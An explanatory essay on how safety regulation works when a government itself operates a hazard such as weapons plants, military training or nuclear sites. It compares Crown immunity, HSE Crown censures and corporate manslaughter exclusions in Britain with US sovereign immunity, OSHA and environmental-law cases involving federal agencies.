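# Independent safety regulation when the state itself operates the hazard

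## What changes when the state runs the hazard

Safety regulation is the set of laws, inspections and penalties through which a government controls dangerous work. Most of it is designed for work done by somebody else, such as a chemical company or a private power utility. But governments also make nuclear weapons, put reactors in submarines, fly military aircraft and look after radioactive waste, and some now build or run advanced AI systems. A ministry, agency or armed service that runs such a hazard is a *state operator*, whether it uses its own staff or pays a contractor. The same state then writes the safety law, does the work, pays any fine and decides what stays secret.

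### How regulation works on a private firm

The law makes a person or body, the *duty holder*, answerable for controlling the risk. At a hazardous plant, the duty holder usually has to write a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the activity is safe enough in a stated setting. A regulator judges the argument and inspects the site to see whether practice matches it. If the regulator is not satisfied, it can withhold a licence or order the work to stop. A firm that breaks the law can be taken to court and fined, and it may lose customers because of the publicity.

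Firms respond to all this because breaking the rules is expensive. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, start from that idea and ask what happens to it when the regulated body is a public agency. Their reasoning fits into one line. An organisation complies when

D + M < p(1 − a)F + R

Here D is the direct cost of complying and M is the added difficulty of raising the money. On the other side, p is the chance of a penalty, a is the chance of overturning it on appeal, F is the penalty, and R is the indirect loss from a bad reputation. Konisky and Teodoro assume that D and F are the same for a firm and an agency. The other terms all differ in ways that weaken an agency's incentive to comply. An agency's managers need political approval to raise revenue, so M is higher. Regulators penalise agencies less readily and agencies win more of their appeals, so p is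 lower and a is higher. R is smaller because an agency faces less competition for customers and capital.

### What weakens when the operator is the state

The state may not have the legal duties that a private operator would have. Under Crown immunity, a British statute binds the Crown only expressly or by necessary implication. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue or penalise the US government unless Congress has clearly agreed. A *national security exemption* can also remove safety or environmental duties from defence or secret work.

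The safety case also becomes harder to judge. In a weapons programme, many of the people who understand the design are employed by the programme, and the government that runs it also decides who may read the documents. A regulator can therefore have full legal authority and still depend on the operator for the information it needs.

The power to stop work is harder to use against a public agency, because most agencies have no replacement, whereas a competitor can take over from a private firm that loses its licence. Konisky and Teodoro give the example of the US Navy, which the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put out of business. A regulator that can only close the whole activity or do nothing will mostly do nothing, so smaller powers (to halt work in one building, or one type of operation) matter more against a state operator than against a firm.

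Fines raise a different problem when the operator has no shareholders to bear them. *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014) dealt with appeals by two large companies against safety fines in England. Sellafield Ltd, which handled nuclear waste in Cumbria, had sent four bags of radioactive waste to an ordinary landfill site because nobody had calibrated part of its monitoring equipment. Network Rail, which ran the railway infrastructure, had been fined over a level-crossing collision that badly injured a child. The Court of Appeal repeated an older principle that a fine should bring the message home to both managers and shareholders. Sellafield Ltd's profits went to its shareholders, which were large multinational companies, but Network Rail's parent company had no shareholders and put its profit back into the railway. The court upheld both fines. Sellafield Ltd's £700,000 fine was about 2% of its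 weekly income, according to Mondaq, while Network Rail's £500,000 fine in effect reduced the money available for the railway.

The Sentencing Council's *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* (2015), the guideline for courts in England and Wales, requires fines to have "a real economic impact". In some bad cases, courts may accept that a fine will close the firm. They should normally reduce a public body's fine substantially if the body can show that paying it would significantly affect its services. This is sensible for a hospital, whose patients would otherwise suffer for its offence, but it also means that the deterrent weakens as the service becomes more important. Even an unreduced fine may be small relative to a state body's budget. The guideline's normal range for a large organisation ends at £10 million, and although courts may go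 higher for very large ones, a defence ministry with an annual budget of tens of billions of pounds spends £10 million in a few hours.

Only publicity remains, and it works differently on a ministry, which has no share price to fall. Voters and legislators can still punish a minister, but only for what they know about, and a state operator can often classify the facts.

### Sites that the state owns and a contractor runs

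Governments often hire a company to operate the hazard for them. At a *government-owned, contractor-operated site*, the state owns the land and the plant, sets the mission and funds the work, while a company employs the workforce and runs the site under contract. Much of the US nuclear weapons complex works this way. Sellafield had a similar arrangement at the time of the 2014 judgment, when a public body, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, owned the site and Sellafield Ltd ran it for profit.

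When a company runs the site under a government contract, the regulator regains some of the enforcement power it lacks in the previous cases. The company does not automatically share the state's immunity, it can lose its fee, and the regulator can prosecute it without prosecuting a ministry. However, the contractor cannot repair an old building if the government declines to pay for the work. The contract may also oblige the government to reimburse the contractor's fines or legal costs, which leaves the taxpayer to pay them. Anyone who assesses such a site has to read the contract alongside the statute to see who actually controls the risk, because it may not be the company named on the licence.

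### Can one agency compel another?

In *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* (1977), James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal considered policies that succeed only if one agency changes the behaviour of another. They were pessimistic about such policies because they thought agencies can rarely force each other to do anything. *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell 1998) groups their reasons into four categories.

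A regulator has less leverage over a government agency than over a private company. The government can threaten a private hospital with the loss of its Medicare payments, but this doesn't work on Veterans Administration hospitals, which Congress funds separately. An agency can also defend its record by pointing to its other goals. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had a worse environmental record than most private utilities, but could reply that its job was to supply cheap power to poor people. A regulator can end a company's contract or take the company to court, but it has no control over another agency's budget, staff or structure. Each agency also has its own political allies. Wilson and Rachal added that, in the opinion of most constitutional scholars, courts could not settle a dispute between two agencies without breaching the separation of powers.

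In "Can the Government Regulate Itself?" (1977), James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". People who want strong regulation might therefore have to leave daily management in private hands, which is roughly what a contractor-operated site does. The Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam is a good example of the problem. The TVA resisted environmental law over the dam and lost, both before other agencies and in court, but in 1979 Congress exempted the dam.

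Koppell objects that Wilson and Rachal looked only at public bodies, and that private firms may be just as hard to regulate. Regulators of private industry also have competing goals, firms lobby very well, and officials seldom cut off a hospital's funds because it is too blunt a penalty. Koppell then compared sixteen published case studies, eight of public bodies and eight of private ones. Courts took an active part in four of the public cases and two of the private ones, which is the reverse of what Wilson and Rachal would predict. But the numbers are small, and Koppell calls the overall findings inconclusive.

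Konisky and Teodoro later compared public and private organisations on a large scale, using those regulated under the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. The public ones broke the rules significantly more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Wilson and Rachal therefore seem to have been right about the direction of the difference, but "incompatible" is probably too strong, since regulators did penalise some public bodies. However, these were mostly ordinary services such as water supply and power, and a secret weapons plant has more ways to resist regulation than a town waterworks does.

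### The case for leaving safety with the mission

Some people would draw the opposite lesson and keep responsibility for safety with whoever is accountable for the mission. The people who run a plant know it best, and they control the money, staff and timetable. If an outside body has to approve everything, managers may start to treat approval as proof of safety. Something similar happened before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear power station, where the regulatory framework wrongly equated obedience to narrow, complicated rules with safety, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents*.

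Another argument against independent regulation is that a safety regulator answers only for accidents, while a defence minister has to weigh the chance of a reactor accident against the harm if a submarine cannot sail. The regulator may therefore insist on more caution than the country would choose. In secret work, extra inspectors also increase the number of people who know the secret.

Whoever is responsible for the mission is also under the most pressure to deliver it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Japan's economy ministry was still doing both when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists observes that the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union all lacked an independent regulator when they licensed the reactors that later failed. This is weak evidence by itself,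 because the same authorities licensed many reactors that never had a serious accident. There is more direct evidence on Fukushima, where a commission of Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The owner was a private company, so the conflict of interest came from the ministry's two jobs, not from state ownership. When the state also runs the plant, it takes on a third job in addition to promoting and regulating nuclear power.

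An operator can have the main responsibility for safety and still be checked by someone else. INSAG's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017), by an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), assigns primary responsibility for safety to the operator and for independent oversight to the regulator. The real disagreement is over whether the checker should be able to overrule the operator, and where it should be placed.

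### Four places to put the regulator

The state body that runs a hazard may also set and check its own safety rules, which is called *self-regulation*. Its checkers know the work well, but they are in the operator's own line of command, so a safety officer may have to tell a superior that the superior's deadline is unsafe.

An *in-house regulator* belongs to the operating ministry but is outside the chain of command that delivers the work. It may have real power to refuse, until the dispute reaches a minister responsible for both sides. The IAEA uses this kind of arrangement for its own laboratories. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* reported that international reviewers praised it, but recommended that the agency consider formal safeguards for the regulator's independence and review whether it had enough staff and money.

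An *advisory board* is a body outside the operating ministry that can investigate and make recommendations but cannot issue orders or licenses. Its influence depends on whether it can see the evidence and whether anyone has to respond to it publicly. An *external regulator* is also outside the ministry but has the legal power to license, inspect and stop the activity.

An external regulator whose budget a hostile minister can halve may be weaker than an in-house one with a secure budget and the right to publish. Assessing each part of independence separately is therefore more useful than relying on these labels.

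| Part | What to ask | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a statute create the regulator and its powers? | A minister can change them by letter |
| Reporting line | Who can overrule a refusal? | The official responsible for delivery |
| Budget | Who decides it? | The operator, year by year |
| Staff | Who hires, promotes and dismisses inspectors? | Inspectors need the operator for their next job |
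| Access to information | Can inspectors enter any building and read any file? | The operator decides what they need to know |
| Freedom to publish | Can the regulator release a critical finding? | The operator edits or blocks the report |

Formal answers about a regulator's independence can mislead, so it helps to ask when it last refused something the operator badly wanted, and what happened next. INSAG warns against confusing independence with isolation, since a regulator has to talk to the operator constantly. It wants workers, the public and others with a stake in safety to form a third layer of challenge, besides the operator and the regulator. Secrecy weakens that layer, so parliamentary committees with access to secret material have to provide more of the challenge.

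### What international rules require

The main treaty is the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Each member state must license nuclear installations, forbid unlicensed operation, inspect the installations, and enforce the rules, including by suspending or revoking licences. The regulatory body must have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Article 8 also requires an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body concerned with the promotion or utilisation of nuclear energy. A state-owned power company is plainly such a body, so the requirement covers it too. But the article does not say that the regulator must belong to a different ministry, only that its functions must be separate.

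The IAEA's safety standards go a little further. They call for governments to make the regulator effectively independent in its safety decisions and to keep it functionally separate from anyone whose interests could unduly influence those decisions. The standards bind a state only if it adopts them in national law or accepts them as a condition of IAEA assistance.

The Convention is binding, but it has no inspectors or fines. Governments report on their own performance at meetings no more than three years apart, and the other members question them. The IAEA (2024) describes this peer review as the treaty's main innovation.

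The Convention also applies only to "nuclear installations", which it defines as land-based civil nuclear power plants and the storage and waste facilities on the same site that directly serve them. This excludes submarine reactors and weapons factories. A companion treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste likewise defines a nuclear facility as a civilian one. For the hazards that states are most likely to run themselves and keep secret, any duty to separate the regulator from the operator therefore has to come from national law.

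## Finding out which safety laws bind the British state

In Britain, the first step is to check whether a safety statute applies to the state operator. Because of Crown immunity, courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown, which here means the executive government, including its departments and armed forces. An Act that expressly binds the Crown usually does so in a section headed "Application to Crown". If an Act has no such section, a court has to decide whether it binds the Crown by *necessary implication*.

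### When an Act is silent about the Crown

The Supreme Court's current test for whether a statute binds the Crown comes from *R (on the application of Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (Hale, 2017), a case about smoking in prison. A prisoner with heart disease complained that staff and other prisoners were ignoring the ban on smoking in enclosed workplaces, and he wanted a confidential way to report them to the local authority. The government replied that the ban, in the Health Act 2006, did not bind the Crown, so local authority inspectors had no role in a state prison. Hale found for the government "not without considerable reluctance".

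Under Hale's test, a court looks at the Act's words, context and purpose and asks whether Parliament must have meant to bind the Crown. It isn't enough that the Act serves the public good, or that it would do more good if the Crown had to obey it. The court can also consider what the Crown would probably do voluntarily. An earlier court had held that an Act on coroners bound the Crown, because coroners could not otherwise properly investigate deaths for which the state might be responsible. The smoking ban in the Health Act did not bind the Crown. The Act mentioned prisons, most of which the state ran, but Parliament had expressly bound the Crown in another part of the same Act and could easily have done so for smoking.

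A ministry can still adopt a rule that doesn't bind it, such as the smoking ban. But as Hale pointed out, it cannot put up signs saying that smoking is against the law, no inspector can enforce the ban, and a worker who objects has to bring an expensive judicial review. The operator may also be wrong about whether a law binds it. The Prison Service had issued instructions on the assumption that the smoking ban applied to it.

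Hale saw merit in reversing the presumption, so that every Act would bind the Crown unless Parliament excluded it. The government would then have to justify each exemption. She left the change to Parliament, because it had passed many Acts on the basis of the existing presumption.

The first thing to check in a statute is whether it has a Crown clause, because an Act without one probably does not bind the Crown. If there is a clause, it may cover only some Parts of the Act, leave out the enforcement sections, or let a minister grant exemptions. It also matters whether the operator is a Crown body, which a contractor usually isn't.

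### Section 48: a duty without a prosecution

Hale's example of a well-drafted clause was *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 48* (1974). The Act is Britain's main workplace safety law, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces it against Crown bodies. Section 48 separates the duties from the penalties:

| Part of the Act | Does it bind the Crown? |
|---|---|
| Duties to protect employees (section 2) and other people (section 3) | Yes |
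| Inspectors' powers to enter and investigate (section 20) | Yes |
| Improvement and prohibition notices, and seizure of dangerous articles (sections 21 to 25) | No |
| Offences, prosecutions and penalties (sections 33 to 42) | No, but they apply to individual Crown servants |

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) therefore owes its staff and soldiers the same basic duty as any other employer, but no court can convict it under this Act for breaching that duty. People often call this bar on prosecution "Crown immunity" too, which is confusing because the duties do bind the Crown.

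Section 48 also lets a minister exempt the Crown from any of the duties "in the interests of the safety of the State", but only by a formal order. HSE reports that defence ministers rarely use the power, and that the Act does not cover the MoD's work abroad. Other statutes have their own exemptions, including the nuclear licensing rules for defence sites.

A court can still fine individual Crown servants, or imprison them for certain offences. HSE's *Procedures for Enforcing Health and Safety Requirements in Crown Bodies*, which the Cabinet Office issued in 2001, makes this unlikely. HSE had promised in 1975 to prosecute Crown servants only where it would prosecute anyone else, for example for reckless disregard of the rules. It does not prosecute them as substitutes for their department, or for honest mistakes or defects in management organisation. This is fair to individuals, but many of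 the failures that lead to accidents are organisational, and neither the department nor its managers will be prosecuted for those.

### Notices to Crown bodies

HSE inspectors can write to any employer, including a Crown body, to say that it is breaking the law. This letter, called a *notice of contravention*, is less serious than the formal notices that order an employer to fix a problem or stop work. Those statutory notices do not bind the Crown, so HSE issues Crown bodies with *Crown notices*, which look almost the same but have no legal force. A private firm can appeal against a statutory notice to an employment tribunal, while a Crown body appeals to the inspector's manager and then to the head of HSE.

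Marine Benjamin McQueen died in a diving exercise in November 2018. About three months later, HSE served two Crown improvement notices on the MoD over its risk assessments, as the law firm Kingsley Napley reported in *Crown Censure for the MoD after health and safety failings* (2020). A private company that ignores an improvement notice commits an offence, but when a ministry ignores one, HSE can only issue a Crown censure.

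### How a Crown censure works

A *Crown censure* is HSE's formal finding that it would have prosecuted a Crown body if the law had allowed it. The 2001 procedure and HSE's *Enforcement against Crown bodies* set out the steps:

1. HSE investigates and applies the prosecutors' usual test, which is whether the evidence would give a realistic prospect of conviction.
2. It notifies the body's senior management and sends them its case. The body can reply in writing.
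3. A senior HSE inspector chairs a hearing, without witnesses. The investigating inspector explains why the facts would justify prosecution, and the body responds. Trade union or other safety representatives can observe unless, for example, the discussion would harm national security. Members of the public need the body's permission to attend.
4. If the body accepts the evidence, its department informs the minister and HSE publishes the censure.
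5. If the body disagrees, it can ask a more senior HSE official to review the case. If HSE still believes that it is right, its chief executive writes to the department's top civil servant to seek agreement.

The procedure has no further step if a department refuses to agree. A censure is the maximum sanction HSE can impose on a Crown body, and it carries no financial penalty. In Konisky and Teodoro's formula, F is therefore zero, and the ministry faces only R, the damage to its reputation.

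### Two soldiers' deaths

Private Conor McPherson, aged 24, died on 22 August 2016 at the Heely Dod range in Otterburn, Northumberland. His team was firing live rounds at remote-controlled targets at night when a fellow soldier accidentally shot him in the head. HSE found that the British Army had planned the exercise poorly and had not followed several requirements of its own code of practice. HSE censured the Army on 8 May 2024, more than seven and a half years after the death. The Army accepted the findings in full and apologised to McPherson's family.

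Staff Sergeant John McKelvie, a 51-year-old reservist, was learning to drive a Jackal, an off-road military vehicle, at Catterick in January 2019. The vehicle lost traction on a steep climb, went backwards and rolled several times. He suffered fatal injuries, and the sergeant commanding the vehicle seriously injured an arm. According to The Independent, HSE found that the course had moved on to difficult obstacles before the trainees had enough skill. Despite many earlier rollovers, the Army had "failed to foresee what could go wrong". The censure followed in October 2024, and the head of the Army apologised "unreservedly".

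These apologies show that a censure can make a ministry admit fault in public, but there is less evidence that it prevents the next accident. On 25 January 2026, less than two years after the McPherson censure, another member of the armed forces died on the Heely Dod range. The military inquiry will have to establish whether the causes were similar. In any case, a penalty that arrives after five or seven years is poorly suited to changing a training course, because many of the people who ran the course will have moved on.

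The law treats a ministry and its contractor differently, as a case from the Castlemartin range in Wales shows. Two soldiers died there in June 2017 when the gun of their Challenger 2 tank exploded. The coroner at the 2018 inquest said the main cause was that the gun could fire with a sealing part missing, as Forces News reported in *MOD faces legal action over soldiers' deaths in Challenger 2 turret explosion*. Rheinmetall BAE Systems Land Ltd was responsible for producing the safety case, and the MoD for making sure it was suitable and sufficient. In mid-2026, HSE authorised a criminal charge against the company and a censure of the ministry. Neither decision is a finding of guilt, and a hearing has to confirm the censure. If the allegations are upheld, the company could be fined, while the ministry would be reprimanded.

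### How often outsiders take action

HSE's register lists 46 censures from April 1999 to October 2024. Of these, 26 name the MoD or one of the armed services, and others name prisons, a highways agency and HSE's own laboratory. The full total is higher because HSE was censuring Crown bodies before the register began. Hansard, Parliament's official record, lists several censures from 1997 and 1998 in *health and safety legislation breaches* (2002).

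External regulators have rarely taken action against the MoD recently. The *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), by the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's in-house regulator, lists one HSE notice of contravention for the year to March 2026, issued to the Air Force and Army for not assessing noise risks sufficiently. For the previous year, the *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2025) lists three notices in a table, on gas safety, the planning of hazardous training courses and the maintenance of an assault course, but its summary gives the number as two.

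A single notice could mean that defence has become safer, or that HSE has looked less often. The 2026 report gives some reason for caution, since it rates safety assurance as "limited" in five of the eight defence organisations in its summary table. The Defence Safety Authority also took 20 new enforcement actions that year, so outside regulators account for only a small part of the enforcement.

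### How hospitals lost their immunity

Parliament has removed immunity from one large group of state operators, National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. On 26 August 1984, an outbreak of salmonella food poisoning began at Stanley Royd, a psychiatric hospital in Wakefield. It affected 355 patients and 106 staff, and caused or contributed to 19 deaths, according to the minister's statement in Hansard (1986).

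The inquiry heard that a former medical officer had warned the health authority about the kitchen seven years earlier. An environmental health officer said that he would have prosecuted the authority before the outbreak if it had not had Crown immunity. An MP who described this evidence in Hansard (1985) argued that the courts would have forced the authority to act and that the 19 patients might have lived. Nobody can be sure of that, but the evidence that immunity made a difference is more direct here than in most accidents, because an inspector had seen the danger and believed that the law prevented him from prosecuting.

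The kitchen's immunity also came from its ownership and had little to do with the hazard. Stanley Royd opened in 1818 and had no Crown immunity until it joined the NHS in 1948, as another MP noted in Hansard.

The government first proposed to lift immunity only from food law, then added health and safety law (Hansard 1986). The National Health Service (Amendment) Act 1986 made the change without rewriting the safety statutes. It provided that, for the purposes of those laws, health authorities were no longer servants or agents of the Crown and their premises were no longer Crown property. Inspectors could then serve statutory notices on hospitals and prosecute the authorities that ran them. The remaining immunity ended on 1 April 1991, according to the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen.

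This method could work for other state operators, but a hospital kitchen was an easy case because nothing in it was secret and inspectors already knew how to judge a kitchen.

### Corporate manslaughter and the military exclusions

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 went further and allowed government departments, including the MoD, to be prosecuted for a serious crime. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior management's conduct must be a substantial element in the breach. A court can impose an unlimited fine and order the organisation to fix the problem and publicise its conviction. The Act does not create liability for individuals.

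The Act does not cover a public authority's decisions on public policy, including how it allocates public money, so a department may escape liability for a death that follows from a decision not to fund repairs. Section 4 also excludes several MoD activities: operations in which troops face attack or violent resistance, preparation and direct support for those operations, hazardous training that the armed forces need to be effective in them, and all activities of the special forces.

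The Act probably still covers some military deaths. In 2013 a reversing lorry crushed an agency driver at an MoD depot in Warwickshire, and in 2014 a naval technician died while maintaining a lift on a ship in Devonport. Neither death appears to have involved combat or hazardous training. HSE censured the MoD over both, but a corporate manslaughter conviction would also have required proof of a gross breach.

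The training exclusion became controversial after a test march in the Brecon Beacons in July 2013 left three reservists dead and ten others with heat illness. HSE found that the MoD had failed to plan for, assess and manage the risk of heat, and censured it in March 2016. The following month, the House of Commons Defence Committee called for Parliament to change the law so that prosecutors could charge the MoD over deaths in training and selection exercises. The committee considered censure too weak a sanction for such deaths, but did not propose removing the protection for combat.

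The government rejected the change, arguing that the armed forces have to train realistically for dangerous work and that the threat of prosecution could discourage commanders from doing so. This concern is reasonable because soldiers who have only trained in safe conditions may be more likely to die in combat. But the offence requires a gross breach, so a dangerous exercise that the Army had planned competently should not qualify. The defendant would also be the ministry rather than the commander, who can already be prosecuted as an individual. The Defence Safety Authority's 2025 report found occasional risk aversion even with the exclusions in place. So the Committee seems to have had the better argument on training, although the prospect of a long criminal investigation might still make some commanders more cautious.

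## Finding out which safety laws bind United States agencies

In the United States, anyone checking a federal agency's position under a statute has to find out both whether Congress has imposed the duty on agencies and whether it has agreed to the particular penalty. An agency may have to obey a law that nobody can fine it for breaking, much as the Ministry of Defence does under section 48.

### Workplace safety: notices without fines

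The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is the main US law on workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, enforces it. The Act imposes its duties and penalties on employers, but its definition of "employer" excludes the United States, except for the Postal Service, which Congress added in 1998. An army depot with government staff is therefore not an employer under the Act, and OSHA cannot fine it as one.

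Section 19 of the Act covers agencies separately, making the head of each one responsible for an effective and comprehensive safety programme consistent with OSHA's standards. Executive Order 12196, which President Carter signed in 1980, requires agency heads to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, follow OSHA's standards unless the Labor Secretary approves an alternative, and fix dangers promptly. The order does not cover military personnel, or equipment and operations that are uniquely military. It is also less secure than a statute, because a later president can amend or revoke it without Congress's approval.

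OSHA can inspect agency workplaces. An inspector who finds a violation issues a notice that describes the hazard and sets a date for fixing it. If the agency does nothing, OSHA can take the matter to more senior officials. The Labor Secretary also reports to the president each year on how agencies are doing on safety.

Suppose an inspector finds an unguarded metal press at a large private factory and an identical one at an army depot staffed by civil servants. A worker could easily lose a hand, so the inspector rates each violation as serious, with high severity and the higher of two probability levels. The amounts below come from OSHA (2026), the agency's penalty memorandum for the year, and are before any discounts.

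| What the inspector finds | Private factory | Army depot |
|---|---|---|
| The press has no guard | $16,550 penalty | Notice, no penalty |
| The guard is still missing 30 days after the deadline | Up to $16,550 a day, or $496,500 | Notice, no penalty |
| The same violation occurs again later | Up to $165,514 | Notice, no penalty |
| The violation was wilful | $11,823 to $165,514 | Notice, no penalty |

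The first penalty is small for a large company, and discounts can reduce a small firm's penalty for a less dangerous serious violation to $1,085. The daily penalty matters more because it makes delay expensive. The depot, by contrast, can leave the press unguarded for a month without paying anything.

If a company employed the depot's workers under contract, OSHA could normally fine the company. The main exception is the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the nuclear weapons complex. *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, described DOE as the only federal agency whose facilities were essentially exempt from both OSHA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civil nuclear regulator. DOE regulated worker safety at its own sites under the Atomic Energy Act.

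### Standards without permits

Environmental law is more complicated because states do much of the regulating. Sovereign immunity protects a federal site, and so does *federal supremacy*, the rule that a state cannot regulate the federal government. Congress can lift either protection, but only in clear words.

Until 1970, the Clean Air Act only called for federal agencies to cooperate with pollution authorities as far as was practicable and within their budgets. A Senate committee found that agencies had been "notoriously laggard", and Congress then required them to comply with state "requirements" to the same extent as anyone else. Kentucky therefore asked several army bases, two Tennessee Valley Authority power plants and a uranium plant to apply for state permits. The facilities sent the state their emissions data, in one case on the state's own permit forms, but refused to apply.

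In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that federal agencies had to meet Kentucky's emission standards and deadlines but did not need the state's permission to operate. Under Kentucky's rules, a plant without a permit had to close even if it met every standard, and the Court found no clear sign that Congress had wanted to give states that much control over federal sites. If an agency broke an emission standard, the state's only remedy under the Clean Air Act was to sue in federal court.

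The Court pointed out that Congress could change the result by amending the Act, and Congress did so in 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Environmental Laws at Federal Facilities* (1990), Congress responded to the ruling by making agencies subject to "all" state requirements, "both substantive and procedural", in several environmental laws, including the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, the main law on hazardous waste. After that, agencies mostly argued about penalties rather than about whether they had to comply.

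### A weapons plant and its waste

DOE continued to argue that the hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants. Two environmental groups, joined by the state of Tennessee, challenged this in a lawsuit over the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, which made nuclear weapons components in about 260 buildings. The plant was leaking waste containing mercury, PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals) and other pollutants into groundwater and streams.

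The hazardous waste law applied to atomic energy sites only where it was consistent with the Atomic Energy Act. DOE argued that it was inconsistent because the Act barred states from regulating the department, gave DOE the power to set safety standards for its plants, and protected weapons secrets that the waste law would make public. A federal district court rejected all three arguments in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984). Y-12 was already subject to state and local regulation under other environmental laws, and DOE's power to set standards did not seem to be exclusive. On secrecy, the court put the burden of proof on DOE, which had offered only a "conclusory statement" that compliance would reveal secrets. If a real conflict arose, the department could ask the president for an exemption, which it apparently had not done.

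The court concluded that the waste law covered everything at Y-12 except nuclear and radioactive materials. It found that the plant was discharging pollution without the necessary permits, including through more than 200 pipes into one creek. But it ordered DOE only to apply for permits "with all deliberate speed". It imposed no penalty and did not order the discharges to stop, partly because Y-12 was essential to nuclear defence and DOE had already agreed to improvements.

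The ruling was still important. GAO later wrote that, until this lawsuit, DOE and its predecessors had paid little attention to the environmental consequences of their work. By 1990, DOE had long since dropped its claim that it was exempt from the hazardous waste law.

### Fines for past violations

Ohio sued DOE in 1986 over its uranium-processing plant at Fernald, where the government admitted it had contaminated soil, air and surface water with radioactive materials. The two sides settled almost everything except whether DOE had to pay $250,000 in civil penalties for past violations.

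Whether a federal agency could be fined depended on the purpose of the fine. A *coercive fine* enforces a court order, for example by charging a sum for each day of delay, while a *punitive fine* punishes a past violation. DOE accepted that it could face coercive fines, but in *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly agreed to punitive ones under either the Clean Water Act or the hazardous waste law. The penalty sections of both laws applied to a "person", which neither law defined to include the United States. The Clean Water Act did subject agencies to "sanctions", but the majority thought that the word could refer to coercive fines alone.

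Ohio argued that agencies would not comply without the threat of punishment. The majority doubted this, because an agency that defied a court order could face coercive fines just as large. But coercive fines begin only after somebody has found the violation, sued and won an order. An agency that expects to be given time to comply has little financial reason to comply earlier. Coercive fines may also fail when the agency has no money for the work because, according to the Congressional Research Service, courts generally accept a lack of funds as a defence to contempt.

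Three justices dissented in part. They cited figures showing that federal facilities broke the Clean Water Act twice as often as private industry, and that the Defense and Energy Departments' rate of compliance with the hazardous waste law was 10 to 15 percent lower. These figures support the dissenters' view that federal noncompliance was a problem, but they don't show how much of it punitive fines would have prevented.

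### What Congress changed in 1992, and what it left out

Less than six months later, Congress overrode the part of the ruling on hazardous waste with the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*. The Act expressly waives federal immunity from civil penalties, whether "punitive or coercive", for both isolated and continuing violations. The waiver also covers reasonable charges for permits and inspections. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must take administrative action against a federal agency in the same way as against anyone else, although the agency can confer with the head of EPA before an order becomes final. States with approved hazardous waste programmes can also inspect federal sites.

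The waiver has several gaps:

- **Water pollution.** The Act amended only the law on solid and hazardous waste, so the Supreme Court's reading of the Clean Water Act still stands. A state can get a coercive fine against an agency for polluting a river, but not a punitive one.
- **Radioactive material.** The hazardous waste law still excludes material that the Atomic Energy Act regulates. In 1998, GAO listed radiological releases to water and certain radiological waste as the main exceptions to outside environmental regulation of DOE.
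- **Mixed waste.** This is hazardous waste that also contains nuclear material. Congress gave all agencies three years before they could face fines for storing it unlawfully. After that, DOE remained immune from such fines as long as it followed a treatment plan that the state or EPA had approved, and an order enforcing that plan.
- **Crimes.** Prosecutors can charge individual officials under hazardous waste law, but not the agency. They can also charge a contractor, as they did at Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in Colorado.
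- **Exemptions.** The president can exempt a site when the country's paramount interest requires it.

The Act also does not cover accidents that involve no waste. A state may be able to fine a weapons plant over a leaking drum of solvent, while the department itself regulates the reactor or plutonium workshop next door.

Congress had a sensible reason to shield DOE from fines for storing mixed waste. No treatment existed for some of it, so a fine would have punished the department for something it could not yet fix. Congress made the immunity depend on progress. DOE had to list its waste, propose a schedule for treating it and submit the plan to an outside regulator for approval, and it lost the immunity if it missed the schedule.

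### Why EPA rarely takes another agency to court

EPA usually depends on the Justice Department to represent it in court, and the Justice Department has long refused to sue one executive agency on behalf of another. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's reasons are that the executive branch already has ways to settle disputes, such as referring them to the White House budget office, and that the department could not represent both sides. EPA also sometimes lacks the statutory power to act.

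The department's main objection is constitutional. Under the *unitary executive* theory, the Constitution makes the president alone responsible for executing the laws, so only the president or a delegate can settle a dispute between two of the president's subordinates. The department also argues that a lawsuit between them is not a genuine dispute between opposing parties, which federal courts require. Critics reply that the Supreme Court has decided cases between parts of the executive branch, including *United States v. Nixon* (1974), in which a special prosecutor within the Justice Department obtained President Nixon's tapes. The department answers that those cases differ because the president could not freely dismiss the officials on both sides.

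The objection now seems to apply more to lawsuits than to penalties. The Justice Department's *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997) concluded that EPA could itself fine agencies under the Clean Air Act without breaching the separation of powers. But the fines still have to be collected. When the Air Force asked about fines from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Justice Department (1989) advised that a dispute over collecting them should be resolved within the executive branch, not in court. The president, who is responsible for both the regulator and the hazard, may therefore make the final decision.

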